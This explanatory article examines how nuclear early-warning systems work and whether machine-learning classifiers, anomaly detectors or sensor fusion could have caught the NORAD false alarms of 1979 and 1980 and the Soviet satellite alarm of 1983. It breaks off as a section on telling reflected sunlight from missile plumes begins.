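# Machine learning for telling false alarms from real attacks in nuclear early-warning systems

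## How missile warning works and where a false alarm can begin

A nuclear early-warning system uses satellites, radars, computers and command posts to detect a missile attack soon enough for leaders to act before the warheads land. The United States and the Soviet Union built such systems during the Cold War, and Russia inherited the Soviet one. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, Podvig (1994) wrote that the motive was deterrence. A country that detects an attack at launch can get its bombers into the air and fire its land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them, so the enemy gains little by striking first. Launch on warning means firing those missiles on sensor evidence, before any warhead has exploded. According to Podvig, the United States acquired this capability in the mid-1970s and the Soviet Union in 1982.

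A false alarm is a report of an actual or possible attack when there is none. American systems produced serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980, as did a Soviet satellite system in 1983, and in 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off the Russian system. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, pointed out that the time limits push the assessment of warning data towards being almost automatic, which leaves little or no time to recognise an error, let alone correct it. Engineers now hope that machine learning can recognise some of these errors. Whether it can depends a good deal on where in the system the error arises, so it helps to follow a missile through the system first.

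### The warning chain

Suppose Russia fires an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) at the United States. The flight takes about 30 minutes. The motor burns for the first few minutes, and a satellite with an infrared sensor can detect the heat of the exhaust almost at once. Computers then compare the infrared signature with those of earlier launches. After burnout the missile coasts through space, and the next evidence comes from ground radars, which send out radio pulses and detect their reflections from solid objects. Radar measures the trajectory more accurately than the satellite does, which lets analysts estimate the size of the attack and where it will land.

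Radar evidence comes late because radar cannot detect missiles below the horizon. According to Podvig's 1994 article, satellites give about 30 minutes' warning of an ICBM, while radars on American territory give only about 10 and the forward radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska give up to 20. Waiting for radar therefore uses up between a third and two thirds of the available time. Submarine-launched missiles leave less time because they start closer. Satellites give 15 to 20 minutes' warning of them on standard trajectories, and radars often give less than 10.

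American officers wait for a second sensor because of a rule they call dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor that use different physics to both show an attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee, described the rule as a fundamental feature of the American design and an important cross-check on ambiguous data. Something that fools a heat sensor will probably not also reflect radio waves like an incoming warhead. Two infrared satellites that view the same plume from different angles do not satisfy the rule, although they help to locate the missile. Podvig argued that the Soviet Union could not apply the rule strictly because it never finished its radar network, and that this made its satellites more important.

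The senators also describe how warning data reached four command posts in 1980. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed data from every sensor. The other three were Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Pentagon centre's alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the main submarine-warning radar, Pave Paws, fed all four posts directly. The remaining sensors sent data only to NORAD, which processed it and passed on the results. A duty officer at Strategic Air Command could therefore check a warning of a submarine attack on two displays, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD, but had only NORAD's display for much of the radar evidence on ICBMs.

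When the data showed a possible threat, or were merely ambiguous, the posts conferred by a fixed procedure with three levels:

- **Missile display conference.** Duty officers at the command posts evaluate the sensor data. It ends when the NORAD commander judges that the data indicate either the presence or the absence of a threat to North America.
- **Threat assessment conference.** If the commander finds a possible threat, more senior people join, among them the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They assess the threat and direct first steps to protect the forces, such as getting aircraft ready to leave.
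- **Missile attack conference.** If the threat persists, all senior personnel join, including the President. By October 1980 nobody had ever called one.

The names have since changed. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted instruction on missile warning that US Strategic Command issued in 2011. The instruction refers to a National Event conference and a National Threat conference, though newer procedures may have replaced it too. Its division of the work is still useful. Detection is picking out a launch from background noise, discrimination is working out whether the launch threatens anybody the system protects, and notification is getting the result to the command centres.

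### The sensors in use in 2026

The Defense Support Program satellites gave the United States its launch-on-warning capability. They were large spinning cylinders, each with an off-centre infrared telescope that swept across the face of the Earth as the satellite turned (Day, 2026, *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside a payload container*). The first of 23 was launched in 1970 and the last in 2007. The Space Force retired the final two in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

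The Space-Based Infrared System now does their work. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's satellites, says the system's sixth and last satellite began operating in 2023. According to a Chinese-language news report by 林 (2026), *美太空軍退役逾半世紀預警衛星 新世代部署延宕恐現戰力空窗*, the present force consists of six satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which matches the Earth's rotation, and four sensors on satellites in highly elliptical orbits. The launch of the next generation may slip to 2029. In September 2025, the squadron that handles the satellite data in Colorado took over a new processing system, which Space Operations Command credited with gains in speed and accuracy.

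The 2011 instruction lists early-warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain, plus an older radar built to characterise an attack. U.S. Space Force's *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025) describes a newer type, the Long Range Discrimination Radar at Clear, Alaska, which entered service in December 2025. It specialises in distinguishing lethal objects from the debris and decoys around them.

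According to *Early warning*, a reference page on Russian strategic forces, four of Russia's current generation of early-warning satellites may have been working in January 2026. Four could probably keep every likely launch area in view, but reliable detection would probably take the full constellation of ten. The page also lists operational radars at eleven sites, from Kaliningrad to the Irkutsk region. Ukrainian drones struck one of these sites, Armavir, in May 2024, and the state of its radars since then is uncertain.

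### Four places where a false alarm can begin

Near the end of their report, Hart and Goldwater named three sources of unavoidable uncertainty in the system: physical phenomena that resemble a launch, misinterpretation of a real launch, and failures in the computers and communications. Bad data going into a computer and a bad message coming out of one need different remedies, so this section splits the third source in two, giving four types of false alarm.

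*Natural events can look like a rocket motor in the infrared.* The Defense Support Program satellites detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, and the 2011 instruction lists the aurora and solar glare among the sources of noise. Dual phenomenology works best in these cases, because glare off a cloud, for example, gives the missile-warning radars nothing to track.

*A real object is misjudged.* The sensor works properly, but what it detects is not an attack. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo that watched for submarine missiles picked up a spent rocket body in a low orbit, close to falling back to Earth, and generated a false report of a launch and an impact point. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands involved four missiles, one of which produced an unusual "threat fan", the projection of where it might come down. Both events led to threat assessment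 conferences. A second kind of sensor helps less in such cases, because a rocket in flight is hot and solid whatever its purpose, so satellite and radar may both detect it.

*False data enter the computers.* On 9 November 1979, someone accidentally fed simulated attack data into NORAD's computer system, and the displays showed a mass raid that the sensors had not detected. Simulated attack data are meant to resemble real data, so a program that judges them only by their appearance has little basis for telling them from a real attack.

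A false alarm can begin when a message is corrupted on its way out. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in a communications device at NORAD put false missile counts into the messages sent to other command posts. The analysis inside NORAD was correct. Better classification of the sensor data could not have prevented this, because the error arose after that step. A comparison with displays fed directly by the sensors exposed the error.

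### Thresholds, and the trade between two errors

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class, such as "missile" or "not a missile". Engineers usually train one on labelled examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The comparison of infrared signatures that the senators described in 1980 was a simple form of classification, with a record of earlier Soviet launches as its examples.

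Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a detection. Launches mostly score high and harmless flashes mostly score low, but their scores overlap in the middle. Wherever the threshold falls within the overlap, some flashes score above it and become false alarms, while some launches, which may be part of an attack, score below it and go unreported. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both at once requires less overlap between the scores, which takes a sharper sensor, another source of evidence or a better classifier.

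Hart and Goldwater called it a continuing problem to make the system sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections. According to the 2011 instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports for each warning role, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error, and the military weighs these differently for different missions. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, the instruction calls for "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of certainty and openly accepts more false reports. A false report mostly means that soldiers take cover unnecessarily, and the operator who released it sends a cancellation, whereas failing to release a report of a real missile counts as a "mission failure". Warning of a nuclear attack on North America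 is supposed to be nearly free of error, and the instruction repeatedly requires it to be "unambiguous". Hayes thinks this requirement is often misleading, if not delusional, because real information normally arrives degraded. He seems right at least about thresholds, since a score just above the threshold is ambiguous however it is reported. The two missions are also not fully separate, because they use the same satellites and some of the same ground stations.

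Soviet designers may have eased the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms by requiring less of their system. According to Podvig's 2002 history, in practice it had to detect an attack large enough to endanger the Soviet ability to retaliate, but it did not have to detect an isolated launch or cover every launch area. A system that is allowed to miss a single missile can, in principle, require more evidence before it reports anything.

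### Bayes' rule and the rarity of attack

Suppose the threshold is set and an alarm sounds. How likely is it that an attack is under way? The error rates alone cannot settle this. The answer also depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks occur at all, before any sensor has reported. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

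The bar means "given". The top line is the chance that there is an attack and the alarm sounds. The bottom line is the chance that the alarm sounds, whether or not there is an attack.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. A detector catches 99.9% of attacks, and in an hour without an attack it gives a false alarm with a chance of 1 in 10,000, or roughly one false alarm every fourteen months. On an ordinary day the chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 in 10 million. In a grave crisis it is 1 in 1,000. The sums are easiest to follow over an imaginary run of 10 billion hours of each kind:

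| | Ordinary hours | Crisis hours |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| True alarms | 999 | 9,990,000 |
| False alarms | about 1,000,000 | 999,000 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 1 in 1,000 | about 9 in 10 |

So when an excellent detector sounds an alarm on an ordinary day, the alarm is false about 999 times out of 1,000, because there are so many more hours without an attack in which a false alarm can occur. During the crisis, with the same threshold and the same data on the screen, its alarm is real about nine times in ten. The difference comes from the starting odds of an attack, which the alarm multiplies by the same factor in both cases, 0.999 divided by 0.0001, or about 10,000.

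A better filter would make an alarm more likely to be real. But for an alarm on an ordinary day to be as likely true as false, the detector in this example would need a false-alarm rate of about one per 10 million hours, or one in over 1,100 years of continuous watch. No test could run long enough to establish that rate by counting false alarms.

The base rate is the least certain number in the calculation because there is no record of nuclear missile attacks from which to estimate it. In practice, officers and leaders judge it from intelligence and the state of relations with the other side. A leader who overestimates the danger of attack will also overestimate the chance that an alarm is real.

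The crisis column also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same, which may well be wrong. Hayes notes that regional warning crews must normally take two separate actions to release a missile report, to guard against accidental release, but that in a crisis or war the site commander may cut this to one. Crews also have more missiles to assess, any of which they could misjudge. Hundreds have been fired in a day in recent wars, compared with six to 20 in a quiet shift at the Colorado base that watches for them. If a crisis made false alarms ten times as frequent, at 1 in 1,000 hours, then even with the chance of attack at 1 in 1,000, only half of the alarms in the example would be true.

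## False attacks inside NORAD's computers, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980, displays at American command posts showed Soviet missile attacks that no satellite or radar had detected. These alarms are a hard test for machine learning because the false data arose in NORAD's own computers and communications equipment.

### 9 November 1979

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers, gives the fullest early account of the 1979 false alarm. It includes the explanation Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent to President Jimmy Carter. Zbigniew Brzezinski was Carter's national security adviser, and William Odom was Brzezinski's military assistant. According to Brown, a test scenario of a mass attack got into the missile-warning display at NORAD's underground centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. As designed, the computers automatically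 passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the warning was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. An officer at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received data directly from some of the sensors, and within 60 seconds officers there noticed discrepancies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches. Both systems were working normally. Brown wrote that the conference judged the threat false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's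 assessment that there was no attack. The two figures may start from different moments.

NORAD still launched ten fighters, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, left Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the defense secretary on board.

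Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted too. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, wrote that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) wrote of a full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing within two weeks of the event. Wright and Kimball may have mixed in details from June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines.

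The alarm happened while NORAD was testing its new computer system, 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulated attack somehow crossed into the live warning display. The popular explanation, which newspapers printed at the time from Pentagon briefings and Wright repeated, is that somebody put the wrong tape into a computer. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. A tape probably did play some part, because the State Department told NATO allies that a portion of a test tape had gone out by mistake, but that is different from an operator loading the wrong one. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, reported to the Air Force chief of staff after four months of investigation. His staff had traced the failure to a device called the Message Generator Recorder, but still could not reproduce it in a last test in February. He left open whether the cause was human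 error, computer error or both.

NORAD officials had known that testing on the live system was a problem and had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, the live system, 427M, had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, and its initial operating date had slipped from 1976 to 1981.

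The size of the false attack is also uncertain. Brown mentioned only the 200 or so submarine-launched missiles, while a later National Security Archive posting gives 1,400 ballistic missiles. Both figures could be right if most of the missiles on the screens were land-based. Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, gave 2,200, but he may have been describing June 1980.

### 3 and 6 June 1980

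NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. A communications multiplexer, a device that put the computer's results into message form, assembled them. In June 1980 a 46-cent integrated circuit in the multiplexer began to put 2s in place of some of the zeros. The fields that changed and the command posts that received the altered messages varied at random.

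Hart and Goldwater report that at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent all the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Soon the display showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

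Within minutes all the command posts concluded that the data were false. Officers gave three reasons: the sensors had not detected any missiles, the numbers on the displays fed by NORAD did not follow any sequence that a real launch would produce, and different command posts were receiving quite different indications when they should all have had the same data.

Their conclusion did not stop everything the alarm had started. The airborne command post at Andrews taxied into position for take-off and held there. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But under the routine for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave. That aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

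NORAD's engineers then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the false data appeared again. This time both Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw land-based missiles, and bomber crews again started their engines. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum from the same day, records that officers dealt with the warning without calling a threat assessment conference. NORAD switched to its backup computer.

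The diagnosis of a faulty chip was strong but not certain. The Pentagon's research chief, Richard DeLauer, told the House Committee on Government Operations that outside experts thought the chip was very probably the source (*Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems*, 1981). But in July 1980 Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

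The June alarms may also explain a well-known story about a phone call. According to Gates, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say the number was 2,200. Odom called a third time, one minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president, because other warning systems were not reporting any launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 commentary dates the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates's explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, fits November. The time of the call fits June, when the first false warning came at 2:26 a.m., and the Archive's later posting quotes Odom as saying he monitored the Pentagon's conference call that night. June seems more likely, though Gates may have merged two events.

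Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to launching a nuclear war in June 1980, because the people in the system had corrected the machines. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) went further and told Carter that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. Three quick recoveries are weak evidence for that claim. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviets had been testing missiles during an alarm, or if relations had been worse. Such tests would have undermined the officers' best evidence that the alarms were false, which was that the sensors had detected nothing.

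### What a classifier could have judged

A classifier working on satellite images or radar returns would have made no difference in any of these alarms. According to DeLauer, the warning sensors and NORAD's main computer worked without error in June, and the fault was on the circuit board connecting the multiplexer to the communications line. In November the simulated attack also entered the system after the sensors. The classifier would have correctly reported no launches, as the satellites and radars already did. That report would have helped only if somebody compared it with the false display, and officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon made that comparison without a classifier.

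Suppose instead that engineers had put a classifier downstream to examine the attack that appeared on the displays. No country has suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so nearly all the attack examples needed to train it would have had to come from simulations. The analysis below is inferred from how classifiers learn, because there is no trial on the 1979 data.

The classifier would probably have scored the data of 9 November as a true attack. Brown's report mentions many quickly identifiable anomalies, and the ones he describes are disagreements between NORAD's display and the sensors. He does not describe anything wrong with the simulated raid itself, and he says that NORAD's staff could not immediately recognise it as false. A program looking only at the raid would have had less information than they did.

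Bayes' rule shows why a better program would not solve this. Let the two possibilities be a real attack and a leaked test:

odds of attack against test, given the data = odds beforehand × P(data | attack) ÷ P(data | test)

The data affect the odds only through the last fraction. As the simulation becomes more realistic, that fraction gets closer to 1, and at 1 the data don't change the odds. The odds without the data depend on other facts, such as whether a test is running at the time.

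A classifier trained on simulated raids as its examples of an attack will learn the simulations' flaws as signs of an attack. It could then score a leaked test higher than a real attack. Adding a third class, "simulation", does not help when the same data would have to serve as examples of both attacks and simulations. Real launches could partly solve this problem. Brown's 1980 memorandum refers to dozens of Soviet test launches a year, and engineers could combine recordings of these into artificial mass raids that resemble real ones more closely. But NORAD would probably want to use the same improved raids in its own tests, and a leaked test would then be just as hard to recognise.

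A downstream classifier is better suited to the false data of June 1980 than to those of 1979. The missile counts changed erratically, and a program trained on simulated raids might well have taken only seconds to rate them as unlikely to be real, while officers took two to three minutes. However, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of an attack, so a quicker verdict would not have stopped crews from starting their engines. The Air Force had to change the instruction itself, and under most conditions the duty officer then had to compare data directly from the sensors with data from NORAD.

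Automated sensor fusion, in which a program combines data from several sensors into one estimate or verdict, could make that comparison faster than an officer can. Where that program sits in the system matters as much as it does for a classifier. NORAD's computers already combined the sensor data, and the false attacks entered at or after that point. Officers could tell the attacks were false because the other command posts had displays whose data did not pass through NORAD. If a fused display had replaced those separate ones, a fault in the fusion computer could have reached every post, and officers there would have had nothing to check it against.

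### Checking where data come from

The attack data on 9 November came from test software, and knowing that would have shown the attack was false, whatever the raid looked like. Brown told Carter that the military had eliminated the possibility of a repetition by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without notice and coordination. Less than four months later, test data entered the system as real data twice in two days.

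The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, engineers were running simulations at a Pave Paws radar site that had not yet entered service. Two runs went well, but in the next the radar's computer treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD, which called a missile display conference one minute after the run began. On 6 March, NORAD was conducting a test with a satellite ground station and the other command posts. An operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, so test data went out as real, and NORAD called a missile display conference four minutes after the order to throw the switch. No forces reacted in either case.

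Good preparation explains much of this. A NORAD general monitored each test. Everyone involved in the test on 6 March had received 72 hours' notice, lights in the NORAD command post showed that a test was in progress, and all the users were on an open telephone line. None of these precautions depended on the data. A label attached to the data could have failed along with the switch, because the switch caused test data to be sent as real. A digital signature, which proves which machine sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, would have a similar weakness. On 5 March the radar's own computer made the mistake, and it would have put a valid signature on the false target.

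The March events also show a weakness in checking NORAD's displays against direct sensor feeds. Satellite data went straight to all four command posts, so false data that entered at a satellite ground station could have appeared on both the direct displays and NORAD's. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent sources go wrong together. Officers would then have had to rely on the radars, which use different physics and different ground stations, and wait longer for their data.

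The most expensive fix was to move testing to a separate site. In September 1980, NORAD began operating a $16 million facility in Colorado Springs with computers equivalent to those in the mountain. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur, because engineers no longer tested software on the live system. It also judged that the November and June failures had been preventable. But it said radar false alarms like those of October 1979 and March 1980 could happen again, because nobody can design a system to cover every exception.

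NORAD dealt with the June fault by changing the messages and the way it checked them:

- **Format.** The line-check message now carried only the status of the communications system and had no fields for numbers of missiles. If NORAD's equipment sent a message that did contain missile numbers, an alarm went off in its command post.
- **Display.** NORAD's staff could now see what their system was sending. On 3 June they had been unable to, which is why they could tell Strategic Air Command, quite truthfully, that they had no indication of a launch.
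- **Error checks.** Programs traced each message through its preparation to make sure that what went out matched what had come in. NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message and the receiver repeats the calculation. A mismatch means that the contents changed on the way. To catch a fault like the one in June, the sender has to calculate the number before the message reaches the faulty chip.

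As an interim measure during a review of the whole system, the command posts also kept a secure telephone line open. Under this arrangement, called Voice Tell, an officer could override a false display by speaking to the others. According to a Pacific Command history posted by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs ordered commanders on 12 and 27 June not to raise their alert or move forces on computer-generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. This order probably did more than any of the technical changes to limit the consequences of a computer fault. However, waiting for confirmation uses up some of the few minutes bombers have to escape an attack from submarines.

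### What an anomaly detector could add

An anomaly detector is a program that learns what normal data look like and flags whatever departs from them, so it can be trained without real or simulated attacks. It would flag a real attack, which would depart further from normal than anything it had processed. But a detector that examined only the raid on NORAD's display would have flagged the false attack of 9 November in the same way.

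Anomaly detection looks more promising as a check on the equipment. The line-check messages went out continuously and normally contained zeros, so engineers would have had plenty of normal data to train on, and a stray 2 would have been easy to detect. The National Security Archive describes a minor false alert on 28 May 1980, six days before the serious one, as a precursor. Before June, NORAD did not record false data from its computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen thought such data might appear two or three times a year. A program that logged every anomaly might have led technicians to the multiplexer before 3 June. That is speculative, since little about the May event is public. A simple log that somebody read might have worked as well.

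For the June fault, a plain check is better than a learned one. If the number of missiles in the outgoing message differs from the number in the incoming data, the message is wrong. This rule needs no threshold or training data, and engineers can test it completely. An anomaly detector would miss some faulty messages and flag some correct ones, and it would add its own software faults to a system that already had too many.

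A learned detector could help where nobody has thought to write a rule, perhaps by checking relations between sensors. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told Brzezinski about a false warning that June from a radar in the northern United States. The radar was among the last sensors in the warning sequence, so a real attack was very unlikely to appear there first, and NORAD found a computer mistake within seven minutes. Officers knew the order in which the sensors should respond. A program might learn subtler regularities, such as the usual delay between a satellite detection and a radar track, and flag data that broke them. But most of the real launches available for training were Soviet tests on tracks that did not threaten North America, so the program would again need simulations to learn how an attack on the United States would unfold across all the sensors.

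The senators also asked whether the controllers who handled the false data so well could have dealt with a real attack that began just after stray data had entered the system. An anomaly detector would have made that harder if it had marked the whole stream as unreliable. In a real attack, early explosions might also destroy some sensors and communications lines, causing the remaining sources to disagree even though none was faulty. A detector that suppressed warnings whenever sources disagreed could therefore cause a missed attack. It would be safer for the detector to keep the warning displayed and prompt officers to check it by telephone.

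## Sunlight read as missiles: the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began at a sensor, unlike the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which arose in the equipment behind sensors that were working properly. A Soviet satellite detected real infrared light from the direction of the American missile fields, and a computer program classified it as missile launches. Because this was a classification error, machine learning is much more likely to help with this kind of false alarm than with the faults at NORAD.

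### The view along the edge of the Earth

The satellite belonged to the Oko system, named after a Russian word for "eye". According to Podvig's 2002 history, the orbits were long ellipses, about 600 kilometres above the Earth at the lowest point and 39,700 at the highest. A satellite moves slowly near the top of such an orbit, so each one could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day. Continuous watch took at least four satellites. The system was designed to have nine, and seven were working in September 1983, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025).

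The satellites did not look straight down. They looked at the edge of the Earth's disk, almost along the surface, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. This works only if the satellite is low in the sky as seen from the missile. If it is too high, the line of sight runs past the missile and down into the clouds. Podvig's 1994 article gives the limit:

cos α = (R + cloud height) ÷ (R + burnout height)

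Here R is the Earth's radius, 6,378 kilometres, and α is the greatest angle above the horizontal at which the satellite can be, seen from the missile as its motor burns out. The formula comes from a right-angled triangle, because a line of sight that just skims the cloud tops is perpendicular to the Earth's radius at that point. With cloud tops at 10 kilometres and burnout at 200 kilometres, α is about 14 degrees.

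The grazing view spared the designers the difficult problem of picking out a plume against sunlit clouds, which takes a detector with many small elements and a good deal of signal processing. The atmosphere also helps at a grazing angle, because the light from the background passes through more air. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of that light near 2.7 and 4.5 micrometres, the wavelengths where plumes are brightest. The designers also chose this orbit because Soviet engineers had flown communications satellites in similar orbits since 1965, and because a satellite hovering over the United States would have been out of sight of every ground station on Soviet territory.

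*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) proposes an explanation for how sunlight set off the alarm. High clouds lie above most of the air that would absorb the light, so sunlight reflected off them loses little on its way out. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so little reaches any one observer. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite, Cosmos 1382, could line up so that clouds over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana acted as mirrors and sent it a concentrated reflection. As the alignment reached one cloud after another, each would have looked like a new launch.

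The three described this as a guess. There is better evidence that sunlight caused the alarm, because a Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The satellite's position can be calculated from its orbit, but the clouds over Malmstrom and the mirror-like reflection are reconstructions.

A simple mirror-like reflection off level clouds seems unlikely to have reached the satellite. Shortly after midnight in Moscow it was early afternoon in Montana, where the sun was roughly 40 degrees above the horizon. A level mirror would have reflected the light upward at 40 degrees, but the satellite was no higher than about 15. Ice crystals or cloud surfaces tilted by a dozen degrees or more could have redirected the light toward the satellite. However, Podvig wrote in a 1994 article that the telescope's grazing view excluded the clouds altogether,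 in which case no cloud could have caused the alarm. Presumably the field of view included a little of the Earth's edge after all, or the light reached the detector by a less direct route.

### The night of the alarm

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre south of Moscow. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was also deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time tuning the system's programs.

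Petrov told David Hoffman for The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999) that a panel in front of him flashed the word "Start", Russian for a launch, just past midnight. Over the next few minutes the system showed more launches, five in all, and the alert changed from a launch to a missile attack. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and that the detection had passed 28 or 29 checks.

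The crew tested the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. Besides the computer's warning, they had a visual picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm any launch. It is unclear how strongly this counted against an attack. In Podvig's account, the operators looked and saw no launches, which is evidence against an attack. Chatham House, a British research institute that studied the incident as a case of decision-making, says poor weather prevented a visual check, in which case the picture was no evidence either way. It also says that readings from other Oko satellites matched the first warning, whereas Forden and colleagues describe a single satellite on watch.

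Petrov told the command post above him that the alarm was false. He took less than five minutes to do so, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He later put the odds that he was right at 50-50.

His best-known reason was the number of missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told Hoffman. He also thought a surprise attack unlikely despite the tension of that autumn. The system was new, its designers had rushed it into service, and it had given false alarms before. The top reliability rating made him more suspicious, because he doubted that a detection could pass every check under those conditions. Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) adds that Soviet radars had detected no missiles.

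### How close it came to war

The BBC article says that Petrov decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if he had. Podvig's 2025 paper disputes both points. According to the paper, the alarm had apparently gone up the chain to the General Staff automatically, before Petrov gave his assessment. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list of incidents, says instead that the false launch data reached the early-warning system's command post but no false warning went to the command centres beyond it. Podvig's version seems more likely because, as Forden and colleagues note, Petrov's later account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information.

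The command post of the early-warning army, the main command centre of the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff all stood between Petrov and any decision. Podvig found no evidence that any of them was about to judge the alarm real. He argues that if one had judged it real, the leadership would at most have sent the "preliminary command". Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The preliminary command opened the channels for such an order, but it was not an order to fire. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

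This is compatible with Podvig's 1994 article, which dated the Soviet capability to launch on warning to 1982. According to the later paper, launch on warning was technically possible, but Soviet procedure didn't rely on it. Soviet planners expected enough missiles to survive an attack for a retaliatory strike, so they were under less pressure to launch before their missiles were destroyed.

An earlier false alarm partly supports this. On 13 January 1978, during a senior official's visit to a radar site in the Far East, the commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling superiors. A simulated attack from China reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed, and nobody had started the retaliation procedure.

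There are two reasons for caution. Podvig acknowledges that documents on Soviet accidents are virtually nonexistent, and that most of what outsiders know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. A lack of evidence that the General Staff was considering action therefore proves less than it would in the American case. The alarm was also small, and Forden argues in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, taking it for an American spy plane, and Chatham House thinks the fear of that period made any warning more believable.

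Podvig has the better case on procedure, because the popular version does not explain how an alarm from satellites alone would have led to a launch order. Nobody knows what the officers above Petrov would have concluded if he had told them the attack was real.

### Telling a glint from a plume

Nobody outside Russia can run a modern classifier on the signal from that night, so the answer has to come from physics and from how other satellites handle reflected sunlight. Reflected sunlight and a missile launch differ in three obvious ways.

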